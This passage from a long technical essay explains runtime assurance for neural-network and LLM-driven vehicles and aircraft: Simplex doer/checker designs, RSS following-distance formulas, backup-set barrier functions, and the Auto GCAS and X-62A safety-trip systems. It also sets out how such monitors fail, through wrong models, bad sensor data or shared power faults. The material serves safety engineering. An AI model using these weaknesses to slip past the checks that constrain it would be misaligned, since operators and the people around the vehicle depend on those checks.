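| Dry, 130 km/h | 90 m | 127 m | No |
| Heavy rain, 72 km/h | 60 m | 60 m | Yes, just |
| Heavy rain, 108 km/h | 60 m | 128 m | No |
| Changing lane | None | Not relevant | No |

The makers can't let the planner drive at 130 km/h or change lanes, because no ASIL D component could catch its mistakes in those situations. This holds even if the planner drives well at that speed and changes lanes better than most people. To allow the higher speed, they would need longer-range sensors that also meet ASIL D.

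Some applications lose much less with a doer/checker design. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that flies over unpopulated areas. Its checker enforces a geofence, a boundary on the map, by ending the flight if the drone crosses it. The checker needs only a reliable position, and ending the flight is an acceptable fallback because few people are below.

### Black-Box Simplex

In the original Simplex, engineers prove in advance that the fallback is safe and derive the switching rule from that proof. There is no direct method for this when the system's motion or its limits are nonlinear. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues therefore have the checker test a specific backup plan in every cycle. Neither the doer nor the controller that writes the backup plans has to be verified, so both can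 be neural networks.

In the motorway car, the planner would propose a command for the next tenth of a second, and the second controller would add a continuation, such as braking to a standstill. The checker would then simulate the whole sequence and accept it only if the car stayed safe throughout and could safely repeat the last command forever. A stationary car would meet that last condition if its designers counted standing still as safe. If the checker accepted the sequence, the car would carry out the first command and store the rest. If the checker rejected it or didn't finish in time, the car would carry out the next command from the stored sequence.

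Suppose the checker has just accepted "hold 30 m/s for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop". In the next cycle, the planner proposes accelerating, and the simulation ends in a collision, so the car starts the braking that the checker approved a tenth of a second earlier. The planner gets control back once a new sequence passes the check.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe sequence in storage, and the checker only replaces it with another safe one, so every command the car carries out comes from a safe sequence, whatever the two controllers produce. A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the doer always keeps control if each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the second controller always finds one, and the checker accepts every safe sequence.

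In one simulated test of the design, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The checker used the stored plan 10 times. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed was 1.7.

The other tests used models of F-16 aircraft, with collision-avoidance networks from a system designed mainly for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the 1,500-foot minimum the researchers had set. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex diverted them less, with a minimum separation of 1,600 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone failed, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least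 1,500.5 feet apart.

These results show that a checker can make a safe system out of two unreliable controllers, but this is harder on a motorway. In the simulations, the stored plan covered every robot or aircraft. A motorway car can't control the car in front, so its checker has to allow for anything that driver might reasonably do. Mehmood and colleagues handle uncertainty by computing all the states the system could reach. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear motion, but they acknowledge that the design's practicality depends on how fast such methods are for other systems.

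The simulation also has to finish in time. In this design, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers chose a new action every two seconds. One processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could therefore look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. If a result were late, the stored plan would take over, which would not be dangerous but would take control from the doer unnecessarily.

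The checker's proof that a plan is safe is valid only if its model of the vehicle is accurate. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this requirement overly burdensome, because proofs made in advance need an accurate model too. But Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so that a Simplex design made for the healthy system no longer works. If worn brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s² and the checker's model assumes 6 m/s², the checker will approve some stopping plans that end in a crash. Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the fallback, but the model, the simulation and the sensor data still need the full integrity rating.

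### The argument that the difficulty has only moved

All of these designs assume that the checker and the fallback are easier to assure than the doer. In a slide presentation, Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are less complex to verify than the network.

On the motorway, a crude checker might use radar alone. Radar detects a stopped lorry, but it also picks up reflections from sign gantries and metal plates in the road. If the checker brakes for every stationary reflection, it will brake where there is nothing to hit, but if it ignores them, it won't brake for the lorry. To reliably tell the lorry from harmless objects, the checker needs more detailed perception, which in practice usually means a neural network on camera images. That network would then carry the ASIL D requirement that the design was supposed to avoid placing on a neural network.

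Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, explain why this problem is so common. Safety requirements are about objects, distances and movements, but cameras deliver pixels. A perception component has to turn the pixels into a description of the scene before a monitor can apply any rule, and its errors carry over into that description. The paper proposes a Simplex-style layer around large pre-trained models, with perception components that output "unknown" when they are too uncertain. This would help with errors the components can recognise, but not with mistakes they make confidently.

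Sha's reliability model gives a rough estimate of how much a more complex backup would raise the failure rate. In the earlier example, the main program and its simple backup both failed in about 0.4% of cases. If the backup became as complex as the main program and the budget stayed the same, both would fail in 3.6% of cases, even with a perfect check.

One reply is that checking a plan is easier than producing one. In Sha's example, developers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however the fast program works.

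Driving has a similar asymmetry. The planner has to choose among thousands of possible paths and weigh progress, comfort and the behaviour of other drivers, while the checker only has to test one path against a few rules. Unlike a sorted list, though, a plan doesn't contain everything needed to check it, because the checker also needs the true positions of the other cars. This argument therefore works for the planning software but doesn't solve the perception problem.

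The other reply is that the checker needs only a conservative answer. It must determine whether something solid could be in the way and how close it might be, but not what the object is. Sha argues similarly that although it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, it is enough to reject any command that might lead to instability. The pedestrian monitor in Yang and Wang's experiment failed when the detector labelled a person as a statue. A checker that brakes for any solid object in the car's path would not need the label. Certified control and Perception Simplex apply this idea to the checker's own perception.

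I think the conservative reply is the stronger of the two, but it turns every doubtful case into an intervention. The replies succeed where safety depends on a few quantities that simple sensors can measure, and where an unnecessary intervention does little harm. Speed limits and geofences meet both conditions. An aircraft on a taxiway comes close, since stopping there mostly just causes a delay.

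The objection holds where safety depends on what something is or what someone will do next. On a city street, a checker could assume that every pedestrian on the pavement might step into the road, but then the car would hardly move. If the checker assumes less, it has to predict what people will do, which is one of the hardest parts of the doer's job.

Some motorway hazards are easier to check than others. Radar directly measures the distance and speed of a moving car in front, so a simple ASIL D checker for that hazard is plausible. A stopped lorry is much harder at 108 km/h, because the checker has to decide 90 metres away and a false alarm means hard braking in fast traffic. At 60 km/h, the limit of BMW's traffic-jam system, the same fallback needs only about 31 metres to stop. The checker can then ignore everything further away, and a mistaken stop is less dangerous.

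Even an expensive checker has the lasting advantage that it can stay the same when the doer changes. ASTM lists this among the benefits of runtime assurance, because developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The makers of the motorway car could retrain the planner every month and keep the evidence for the checker, as long as the checker's safety case doesn't rely on how the planner behaves.

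## How a safety envelope is computed

A rule that the two cars must not touch would be far too weak for the motorway car's checker. Suppose the car is one metre behind the one in front and both are doing 30 m/s. The cars satisfy the rule, and the gap stays open as long as both hold their speed. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 4t² metres in t seconds and closes after half a second. A fallback that needs half a second to apply the brakes would start braking at the moment of impact. Even if it braked instantly at 6 m/s², the cars would touch after one second.

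*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every situation that breaks no limit now, including a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The safe set contains only the situations from which the system can stay within the limits forever. It must be invariant, meaning that the fallback can keep the system inside the set once it is there.

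The situations in the set depend on the fallback. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² can safely follow more closely than one that can brake at only 4 m/s². Control engineers use the term "viability kernel" for the largest invariant set that any controller could achieve within the limits of the brakes and motor. A smaller invariant set is also acceptable, but it makes the checker intervene earlier than necessary.

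An invariant set is the mathematical form of the fallback condition, which requires that a safe action exist from every state the checker permits. To compute a safety envelope, engineers look for a large invariant set and a membership test that the checker can finish within each control cycle.

### The RSS following distance

For a car following another, the test is a single formula. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It does not promise that the car will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from driving into it. One of its five rules is not to hit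 someone from behind.

The distance is calculated for the worst case. The rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at v_f when the front car brakes at b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and until then it accelerates at a, because that is the worst thing its planner could do. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

- During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + ρa.
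- Braking from that speed to a stop takes another (v + ρa)²/(2b_min).
- The front car covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops.

The rear car must not end up past the front car, so the minimum gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if the result is negative:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 82.7 and the minimum gap to about 42 metres. A car at 30 m/s covers these gaps in 2.8 and 1.4 seconds.

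Comparing only the stopping points is enough here because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula fails when the rear car has the better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car needs 35 metres less to stop. But the rear car responds late, so the cars would touch after about 1.4 seconds unless they started at least 2.4 metres apart. They added an equation for this case.

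The first version of the RSS paper made the safe distance too long by aρ²/2, because it treated the rear car as travelling for the whole response time at the speed it reaches only at the end, as Braun (2018) explains in *Minimum safe distance*. This error was on the safe side and comes to under 40 centimetres in the worked example. Researchers have since formally verified the same-direction rule in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023).

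The formula becomes a driving rule when combined with a prescribed reaction, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. When the gap falls below the minimum, the car's acceleration must not exceed a during the response time. The car must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is sufficient again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped until then. They prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. No collision can happen while the gap is sufficient, and when the gap becomes insufficient, the car has just enough room to complete the response. The response ends with a sufficient gap or a stationary car, and the same argument then applies again.

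The gap will often be below 42 metres during the response. The proof still holds, because the 42 metres already include the distance needed for the response. The invariant set therefore includes both the situations with a sufficient gap and every stage of a response that began on time.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, emphasises that the condition uses only present values, so the checker can judge future safety from two speeds and a gap. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how this fits the Simplex pattern, in which the fallback carries out the proper response and the switch returns control to the doer only when the condition holds with some margin. When several cars are nearby, the checker calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the lowest.

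### What the assumptions claim about the world

The table lists the factual claim that each parameter in the formula represents and shows how the 42-metre distance changes if engineers choose a different value.

| Parameter | Claim | Distance with another value |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 s | The car brakes within half a second of the gap becoming too short | 66 m at 1 s |
| a = 3 m/s² | The planner never accelerates harder than this before the brakes act | 34 m at 0 m/s² |
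| b_min = 6 m/s² | The car can always brake at least this hard | 83 m at 4 m/s² |
| b_max = 8 m/s² | The car in front never brakes harder than this | 53 m at 10 m/s² |

Engineers can make the claim about acceleration true by limiting the motor, and they can measure the response time. The two braking claims are harder to support because they depend on the road and on other cars.

Koopman and colleagues list many things that weaken a car's own braking, including overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres, worn tread, and interactions between the brakes and the stability control. Tyres also have limited grip, so a car in a tight bend can't use all of it for braking. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity reduces braking by about 0.6 m/s². This alone increases the 42 metres to 51 if the assumption about the front car stays the same.

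The safe gap depends on how hard the car in front can brake. Koopman and colleagues write that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some on public roads probably can. Some owners fit better tyres and brakes. If a gap of 42 metres was calculated for a limit of 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 11 metres too short. In the worst case, the front car has already stopped when the rear car hits it at nearly 12 m/s.

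Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold in this situation. They describe choosing b_max as a trade-off, since a very high value covers nearly every car but makes driving extremely defensive. With no limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, that means a gap of 98 metres, and normal traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the values.

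Koopman and colleagues divide the operating conditions into small regions, each with its own parameters and proof. They object to a single set of worst-case values because a distance that is safe on an icy hill would make the car useless on a flat, dry road. They also decline to put probability distributions into the formula, which could lose much of the benefit of a proof. With separate regions, the uncertainty lies in whether the car has identified the right one. A change in conditions halfway through braking, such as a patch of ice, remains especially difficult to handle.

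### Simulating the fallback

The RSS formula is short because both cars move in a straight line and brake at a constant rate. For an aircraft in a turn or a car that is starting to skid, engineers usually can't write a formula for the safe set. Finding the set exactly means solving a partial differential equation, which becomes impractical as the number of variables that describe the system grows (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). In the backup-set method, the checker works out whether the system's next state belongs to the set without computing the whole set.

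Engineers supply a set L of states that respect the limits, a smaller set K inside it, and a fallback controller. The fallback must never command more than the brakes or motor can deliver, and once the system is in K, the fallback must keep it there. If φ(t, x) is the state that the fallback reaches t seconds after starting from state x, the envelope for a simulation of T seconds is

E = { x : φ(t, x) ∈ L for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ K }

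Each cycle, the checker predicts where the doer's command would take the system by the next cycle and simulates the fallback from there. It permits the command only if the whole predicted path stays within the limits and ends in K. Otherwise the fallback takes over from a state that passed the same test one cycle earlier.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) includes the theorem that E is invariant. A system in E that follows the fallback stays within the limits for T seconds and then remains in K, which is also within the limits. At any point, its remaining path has the same properties, so it is still in E. With T = 0, E is just K, and a longer simulation makes E larger. E is normally smaller than the viability kernel, as *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes, so the checker will reject some safe states.

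RSS is a hand-solved case of this method. The limit is that the cars must not touch, K contains situations where both cars have stopped, and the fallback is the proper response. On a straight road, a simulation with the same worst-case assumptions would also give 42 metres.

K can include states in which the car is moving. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions and a verifier checks them. The car always has a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a state it can keep up indefinitely, such as following the traffic under a provably correct adaptive cruise controller.

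The harder the fallback brakes, the larger the envelope. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the same inductive idea to cars, and its evaluation used a fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise. A more comfortable manoeuvre takes longer, so the car has to predict further ahead and drives more cautiously. Of the two RSS distances, the one for the gentler fallback is nearly twice as long.

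Unlike Black-Box Simplex, this method uses a fixed fallback, and engineers must prove in advance that the fallback keeps the system in K. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) reports that in earlier designs, engineers mostly chose K by physical intuition and did not necessarily verify that the fallback kept the system in it.

Gacsi and colleagues offer a systematic construction and apply it to a car whose left and right wheels are on surfaces with different grip. Braking each side as hard as possible can spin the car, and braking both sides equally makes the car take longer to stop. Their controller lets the car rotate and slide sideways within fixed bounds, which shortens the stop. They tested the controller only in simulation, and it assumes the driver's steering angle changes slowly.

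*SanDRA* plans around other road users' most likely paths but checks safety against all the positions they could legally reach. The simulation usually tests the limits only at separate instants, which Gacsi and colleagues acknowledge may weaken the guarantee. If those instants are widely spaced, a checker could miss the collision that Koopman and colleagues found, in which the cars overlap briefly in the middle of braking.

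### Switching, blending and filtering

The envelope determines when the checker must act but not how strongly. Simplex switches completely from the doer to the fallback at the edge of the envelope.

Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands instead. If h is the smallest margin along the simulated path, the system receives

command = (1 − λ) × doer's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

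and λ = 1 if h is zero or negative. Far inside the envelope λ is close to zero and the doer has almost full control. At the edge the fallback has all of it. Singletary and colleagues used this design to limit a human pilot's commands on a modified F-16 fighter jet.

Another design alters the doer's command as little as possible. It uses a control barrier function, a function h that is positive inside the envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter picks the command closest to the doer's that satisfies

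rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The system may therefore approach the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets, and at the edge it may not move outwards at all.

For the motorway car, a simple barrier function is the gap minus 1.4 seconds of driving at the current speed, which is zero at 42 metres and 30 m/s. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². With α(h) = 0.5h for the filter and β = 0.2 per metre for the blend, the car would accelerate as follows, in m/s²:

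| Gap beyond 42 m | Switching | Blending | Barrier-function filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | +2 | +1.9 | +2 |
| 7 m | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 m | +2 | −3.4 | +0.7 |
| 0 m | −6 | −6 | 0 |

The switch does not override the planner until the last moment, then brakes hard. The filter settles the car at the edge without braking at all. The blend holds the car back well before the edge, and 7 metres out the two commands cancel, so the car stops closing the gap although the planner still commands it forward. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list such unintended equilibria among the problems of blending and consider blending hard to certify.

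This barrier function isn't valid, even though the filter looks best in the table. When the gap is 42 metres and the front car has slowed to 20 m/s, the rear car would have to brake at 7.1 m/s² to satisfy the condition, but it can only count on 6. A control barrier function is valid only if some achievable command satisfies the condition at every point of the envelope. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) describes finding a valid one as an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

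The backup-set method avoids this problem. The filter applies the barrier condition along the whole simulated path, and the backup controller's command always satisfies it if engineers choose α suitably. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this as inheriting feasibility from the backup controller. However, the filter has to calculate how a small change in the present state would alter the simulated path. Singletary and colleagues chose blending partly because this calculation scales poorly to systems as complex as an aircraft.

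Jäger and colleagues prefer a switch over a filter for small computers with tight deadlines. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and small fluctuations near the edge of the envelope can turn its constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. They tested a switch on a mobile robot with a learned controller, and deciding whether to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. But if engineers underestimate the region from which the fallback can recover, the switch takes control from the doer too early.

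Switching also leaves less to verify, which helps when the checker has to meet ASIL D. Its weakness in a car is the jump in acceleration from +2 to −6 m/s², which the passengers and the driver behind will notice. Designers can soften the jump by adding an earlier, gentler stage of braking, but braking then starts at a longer gap.

### What the proofs guarantee

The proofs behind these designs show that if the system starts inside the envelope, moves as the model predicts and receives the commands that the checker selects, it stays inside, whatever the doer outputs.

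The guarantee covers only the limits that engineers have written into L. For the motorway car, the guarantee is only that it will not hit the car in front. Invariance also doesn't imply that the system will return to normal operation within a given time. Adhikary and Dey criticise existing fallbacks for lacking such a deadline and design theirs to meet one.

Everything else depends on four premises.

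The model of the motion has to be accurate, as in Black-Box Simplex, but engineers can allow for small departures from it by including a bounded disturbance. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) does this for a car approaching a stationary obstacle, in a form that a theorem prover can check. If the car is travelling at speed v and brakes at B, and a disturbance of up to D may push it forward, it needs a distance of v²/(2(B − D)) to stop. At 30 m/s, with B = 6 m/s² and D = 1 m/s², that is 90 metres, compared with 75 metres without the disturbance.

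Fulton and Platzer also generate monitors that compare the observed motion with the equations while the system runs. If the two disagree, the proof no longer applies, but the system can at least detect this. Weak brakes are hard to catch this way because they cause no mismatch until the car brakes hard, when it already needs them.

The estimate of the present state has to be correct. The formula uses the true gap, so a checker that overestimates the gap by 10 metres will let the vehicle follow 10 metres too closely. Koopman and colleagues add that sensor noise rules out a perfect proof, because a run of bad measurements is always possible. Averaging more measurements would make this less likely, but vehicle control may not leave enough time.

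The safety argument holds only if other road users keep within the assumed bounds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* states that no one can ensure future safety without such assumptions. A car that merges 15 metres ahead breaks the induction, because the gap suddenly becomes too short for the response. Braking can also create danger. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of fallback methods, warns that the fail-safe manoeuvre may provoke a collision when other drivers don't behave as assumed.

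Finally, the actuators have to do what the fallback commands, as quickly and strongly as the model predicts. Singletary and colleagues modelled the F-16's response as a simple lag, and the real aircraft briefly exceeded its load limit by fractions of a g. They suggest adding a margin or using a more detailed model. ISO 26262 suits this premise well, because engineers can develop the brakes and the path to them to ASIL D. They can't do that for the road surface or the car in front, so b_min and b_max have to come from measurements of how slippery roads get and how hard other people brake.

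## Aircraft: Auto GCAS and the X-62A

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a checker that simulates its own fallback. It repeatedly computes an escape manoeuvre and takes control when any further delay would make the escape fail. The doer is a human pilot, so the record of Auto GCAS is evidence about checkers and fallbacks but not about neural networks. Machine-learning software has flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, since December 2022, under an older and simpler checker.

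### A recovery path and a map

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, typically after passing out from high g-forces, becoming disoriented or concentrating too hard on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

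Engineers had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had acquired six different warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and some of the systems warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital elevation map. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own motion, locate the aircraft on the map. Auto GCAS scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points. It also continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. If that path meets the profile, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot. Converging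 arrowheads on the pilot's display and a sound announce the manoeuvre. The pilot can override the system or pull harder. The first pilot it saved pulled harder, reaching 7 g.

This is essentially the backup-set method with the terrain profile as the limit and the pull-up as the fallback. Because the test uses a predicted path, it adapts to how the aircraft is flying. If an aircraft with level wings dives at speed V and angle γ, and pulls up at n times the force of gravity without changing speed, it loses

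height = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

before it stops descending. At 250 m/s (about 490 knots) and 5 g, a 30-degree dive costs 210 metres and a 60-degree dive costs 750 metres. Rolling level takes extra time, and every half second of delay in the steeper dive costs another 108 metres.

The makers of the F-22's system kept the automatic recovery manoeuvres but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude. In the example, a trigger 750 metres above the ground would be just high enough for the steep dive, but in the shallow dive it would take control from the pilot more than four seconds earlier than necessary.

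### Why recovery ranks last

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked the "Do No Harm" requirements first and the "Do Not Interfere" requirements second, both above preventing a crash.

To do no harm, Auto GCAS must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. It must stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at speeds too low for the recovery manoeuvre, at angles of attack so high that the wing is close to stalling, and whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed. To avoid interfering, it must not act during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off and choose the level of protection. The terrain data must be accurate enough to prevent false interventions, known as nuisance activations.

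Burns's team had pilots dive at the ground from many angles to work out how late the system could act. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore designed Auto GCAS to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too little for a pilot but enough for a computer. Pilots don't get that close on purpose, so an activation should rarely interrupt a maneuver the pilot intended.

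This ranking would be wrong for the motorway car. Auto GCAS can stand down after a sensor failure because the Air Force already trusts the pilot to fly without it, and the aircraft is then no worse off than any F-16 before 2014. The neural planner isn't trusted to drive without its checker, which carries the whole ASIL D requirement. If the checker loses its sensors, it has to stop the car, even if this badly disrupts the journey.

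### Saves and crashes

Independent engineers can't easily examine the reasoning behind Auto GCAS. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) states that no known unclassified study presents a complete design that avoids nuisance activations, respects the aircraft's limits and could be certified. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the flight tests and the service record.

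The Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA completed 103 test flights of Auto GCAS before handing it over in 2010. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014 and counted its first save that November. The most recent total is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave that figure when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's undated page gives the same totals but still describes the June 2019 installation on F-35s as a plan, so the count may be out of date. Popular Science describes two of the saves, about six months apart over Nevada, both after the pilot lost consciousness. The US Navy is also about to install the system on its Super Hornets and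 Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Twelve saves show that the whole chain, from map to pull-up, works in real emergencies, but they aren't enough to calculate a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s hitting terrain. This is the developer's own figure, and checking it would require knowing how many crashes happened despite the system.

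At least one F-16 crashed after losing Auto GCAS in flight. In May 2023, an aircraft in South Korea lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, in cloud. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) summarises the Air Force's investigation. In less than 30 seconds, the inertial navigation, the horizon lines on the pilot's display, the radio and Auto GCAS all failed. The main and backup horizon instruments disagreed, and the pilot could not work out which way was up. He came out of the cloud too low and too steep to recover, and ejected 710 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS is designed partly to save disoriented pilots near the ground, but the power failure that disoriented this pilot also disabled the system, a common-cause failure of the doer's instruments and the checker.

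In December 2023, another F-16 from the same base crashed into the Yellow Sea after its combined GPS and inertial unit failed in cloud. The backup horizon misled the pilot, who ejected safely. Investigators thought a loss of power was the most likely cause, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). The article does not mention Auto GCAS, but the system was probably unavailable, because it takes its position from GPS and inertial data and must not act when a supporting subsystem has failed.

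A checker of this kind depends on many other parts of the aircraft. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes a different ground-collision system, developed under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Its functions are spread over mission management, flight control, inertial navigation, engine control and the management of electromechanical equipment. The demanding rating for such a checker therefore has to cover more than the software that predicts the path.

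Auto GCAS also does not cover collisions between aircraft, which the laboratory put at 24% of F-16 operational losses, and its pull-up could cause one. A separate system, Auto ACAS, handles these collisions with nine escape manoeuvres. Aircraft exchange signals through training pods to coordinate which ones to fly. This suits training exercises, where most F-16 collisions occur. When an F-16 hit a civilian Cessna and killed the two people aboard, Auto ACAS could not have helped unless the Cessna had also carried a pod. The laboratory then had to combine the two systems so that avoiding one hazard would not steer a pilot into the other.

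### The X-62A and its safety trips

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to evaluate experimental flight controls. Because experimental software may contain any mistake, the aircraft has its own checker. According to The Air Current, this checker monitors over 200 limits and was proven in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board.

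The Air Force upgraded the aircraft in 2022 so that machine-learning software could fly it, but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He also said that every flight test had counted as "low risk", which means no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) say the trips may monitor quantities such as the position and speed of the control surfaces, the angle of attack, the g-load, the airspeed and the roll angle. The limits are set well inside what the aircraft can survive, so the safety pilot has room to recover it. Limits like these prevent loss of control and structural damage, but they don't stop the aircraft from hitting another one, because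 they concern only the aircraft's own state.

The first flights with AI agents took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. In 12 flights, the agents fought simulated opponents, some beyond visual range and some in dogfights. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could switch between agents in minutes and fly an updated one within hours. An official from one of the programmes attributed this speed to the safety trips. Sha made much the same argument for Simplex, that the doer can change often if the checker doesn't have to.

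Some of those flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that ACE made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

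The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler doesn't say how many automatic trips there were, so it is unclear how often the agents approached a limit. The flights also didn't test whether the safety trips could prevent collisions, because that depended on the pilots and on how the team had planned the engagements.

In Have Remy, a later test with a harder task for the agents, the X-62A practised evading simulated missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that engineers chose the agents that performed best in simulation, and that pilots took off, used a tablet computer to hand control to the AI and stood by to take it back.

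In HAVE HEAT, an agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights against a real T-38 jet, which it located with a live infrared sensor. In a parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Air Force installed another company's agent and evaluated improved constraints designed to keep agents within limits that the operator sets. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* covers both campaigns, which together took about three months.

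HAVE HEAT is closer to the motorway problem because the agent had to find its target with a sensor. But limits on the aircraft's own motion do not depend on that sensor. If the agent tracked something other than the T-38, it would fly a useless intercept, though the checker would still measure g-load and airspeed correctly. The motorway car's checker needs information about the outside world because it has to enforce a gap to another vehicle.

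### Guardrails

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails, their blending design, on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They completed 14 test points (planned manoeuvres) and published the results in 2026. Guardrails is also meant to supervise AI, but in these flights it supervised a human pilot whom the team had told to push against the limits.

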